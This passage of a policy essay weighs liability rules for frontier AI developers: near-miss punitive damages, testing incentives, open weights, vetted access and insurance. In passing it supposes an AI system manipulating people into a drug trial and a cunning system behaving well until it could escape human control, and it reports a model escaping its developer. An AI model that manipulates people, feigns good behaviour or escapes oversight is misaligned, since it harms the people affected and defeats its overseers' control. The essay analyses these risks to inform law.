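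Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a judgment larger than its assets may rush out another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He thinks this would happen less under a negligence rule, because the developer could still win its case and would not want the jury to see it taking more risks.

### Charging for near misses

Weil concedes that a developer facing bankruptcy has no reason to care how much larger the harm might be. He proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. If a model did modest harm in a way that showed it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk as well as the harm. He imagines an AI system running a drug trial that can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted that. A more cunning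 system might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, there is a 1 percent chance of a near miss each year. A $10 billion award for a near miss would then make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm. If near misses are only ten times as common, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could be counted on to pay. Weil accepts this limit and thinks governments may need to approve models before release, as they do drugs, if near misses prove rare.

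Punitive damages for near misses would address insolvency better than a choice between negligence and strict liability, because the developer pays while it still has money. But a court would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe from one small incident, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. Legislators would also have to change the law, since punitive damages now require something like malice or reckless indifference.

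A developer could also reduce near misses without reducing the danger. Most near misses that reach a court would probably come from models in public use, so the developer could cut back on public releases and keep using its strongest models internally. Ramakrishnan notes that developers already use such models internally to speed up AI research, and he reports that one has escaped from its developer and caused trouble outside. Courts would therefore need to ask how closely a small harm was connected to a large risk, or developers would learn to prevent only the kind of accident that leads to lawsuits.

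The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't make developers pay for near misses. It lets the state seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more when the harm is to critical infrastructure, but these penalties do little to deter a developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway.

### Reasons not to look

Near-miss damages would also make it expensive to discover a near miss. A record of a test that went badly can help a victim show that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, so developers have an incentive not to test. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because society relies on developers to find out what their models might do. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and disclose.

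Strict liability would weaken this incentive by making what a developer knew matter less, though that knowledge could still increase punitive damages. It would also strengthen the incentive by making proof that the model caused the harm matter more, because the victim would need to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack. The developer probably has a log if the attacker used a model on its servers, but may have no record if the attacker downloaded the weights.

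In an invented example, attackers do $200 million of damage a year with a model that stays on its developer's servers, and victims can trace 80 percent of it. If the developer releases the weights instead, attackers do $1 billion of damage a year, but victims can trace only 5 percent. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $160 million a year if it kept the model on its servers and $50 million if it released the weights, even though releasing them does more harm. Under negligence, a jury could find the developer at fault for releasing the weights without a good reason, which gives it at least some incentive to keep them private. The five-year rule in the model bill doesn't solve the tracing problem, because victims would still have to show which model the attacker used.

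Lawsuits also uncover information. Under negligence, a victim's lawyers have to investigate how the company made its decisions, as the allegations about GPT-4o's release suggest they will. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private suits have helped start car recalls, and studies finding that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the payments do. Strict liability would give lawyers less reason to investigate, though those seeking punitive damages would still have to.

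He suggests that legislators could add extra damages when a developer had not looked for the harm its models caused, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for that failure. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that outsiders must have the legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation modeled partly on nuclear power and aviation software. A duty to test and keep records would help because developers could no longer gain by staying ignorant. The evaluators would also need some independence. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside evaluators used to work for the developers, and that they need the developers' permission to study their models.

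### What developers would stop offering

A strictly liable developer would probably give up open weights first. It can't monitor or recall released copies, and it earns little from them directly. Like DuPont, it would be risking large claims for a small part of its business. Outside researchers would lose the chance to study the models closely, and users would lose a way to keep private data on their own machines. Open weights also stop a few companies from controlling the most capable AI.

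Withdrawal would make people safer only if attackers could not get something similar elsewhere. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Weil admits that courts may struggle to collect from foreign developers that have few assets in the country where the harm occurs. If American developers stopped releasing weights, some users would turn to foreign developers that victims could not effectively sue. Even so, a year's delay might give defenders time to fix their software.

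Developers might also remove particular abilities. Refusing to help design new pathogens would affect few people with a legitimate need. Removing hacking ability is a harder choice, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Anthropic says one of its models found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. A developer that must pay for each attack but earns nothing for each one prevented has a reason to remove this ability. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could clearly distinguish the ability to attack infrastructure autonomously from the ability to find weaknesses in ordinary code.

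The model bill's thresholds would exclude most coding help, since a theft from an online shop is not a catastrophe. But a significant disruption of critical infrastructure counts regardless of its cost, and a water company's software has many of the same flaws as other software, so coding help could still lead to liability.

Developers can instead release a model only to users they have vetted. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI lets users and companies apply for access to its models for riskier security work. Anthropic has also released a model that routes questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker one.

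In another invented example, 10,000 organizations want a model that finds security flaws. Ten of them plan attacks that would each do $500 million of damage, and the rest would each avoid $1 million in losses. The developer charges each customer $100,000.

| Release | Net gain to society | Developer's fees | Damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | about $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
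| 8,000 honest users and one attacker, after vetting | $7.5 billion | $800 million | $500 million |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strictly liable developer would sell only to the vetted group, which is also best for society. This selection helps because the developer excludes users mainly for the harm they might do to others. It works partly because a business customer can pay a price that covers the risk, unlike someone asking a free chatbot about painkillers. Nearly 2,000 honest organizations still lose access, probably small, little-known ones that can't easily prove they are trustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI began their vetted-access programs without strict liability, so it isn't clear how much more vetting a new law would bring.

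Developers are less likely to withdraw a whole model, because a frontier model may be most of its developer's business, whereas implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales. If a model had a 1 percent risk of doing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, but a developer worth $500 billion would expect to lose only $5 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the model earned the developer $7 billion and was worth $8 billion to society, the developer would release it even though the expected harm exceeded the benefit. Strict liability may therefore make developers too cautious about everyday answers, because each earns only a tiny fee, and not cautious enough about whole models.

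### Insurance and capped liability

Compulsory insurance could make up for the developer's limited assets, as the bond did in Texas. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, conditions and prices outweigh the drop in care among insured companies. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them.

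Trout recommends requiring the few major developers to buy coverage for catastrophes only, preferably from a single specialized insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which its customers own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so have a reason to want them to be careful. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout finds that this arrangement works best with no-fault liability, or with exclusive liability, which sends all claims to one party.

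One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has capped what American nuclear plants can owe for an accident and made it easier for victims to collect. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation, because a cap removes the reason to prevent the largest disasters. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one can yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI. He also believes the cap and the strict regulations that came with it almost entirely stifled nuclear power, which would be a clear case of withdrawal from an activity he considers about as safe as wind and solar.

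A liability cap weakens safety incentives less if it is high and the developer is insured up to it. In Ramakrishnan's example with three safety programs, a developer with $5 billion that had to carry a $40 billion policy would choose the comprehensive program, provided the premium matched the risk. That is the right choice, although $40 billion is only a fifth of the possible harm. The same cap would not steer a developer from a $5 trillion risk toward a $1 trillion one.

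Insurers would also have to estimate risks that have no history and change with each new model. Trout acknowledges that some insurers in other industries have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. If insurers offered no affordable policy, as happened with the swine flu vaccine, mandatory insurance would amount to a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's bill may accidentally create another obstacle. It voids any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer against claims under the bill. The ban seems aimed at contracts with customers, but read literally it would also void liability insurance, since insurers make the same promise. Legislators who adopt the text should add an exception for insurance.

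### Fears for innovation

According to Weil, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that fifty sets of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them. Weil replies that strict liability gives companies no detailed rules to follow, so there are none to differ between states. He also argues that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to make developers pay for harm that has happened. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional compares advocates of AI liability with the tort reformers of earlier generations, and concedes that the advocates have a point.

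The model bill's computing threshold would spare small developers from its direct effects. But many of them build on weights that larger companies release, so they would suffer if those companies stopped doing so.

Experience with implants suggests that legal costs can drive suppliers away even when they win in court. A rule that applied only to sudden disasters would produce few suits, so those costs should be small. But the clause that adds up deaths over a year could turn ordinary claims against chatbots into strict liability cases. A legislature worried about lost innovation could drop that clause and leave those deaths to negligence law.
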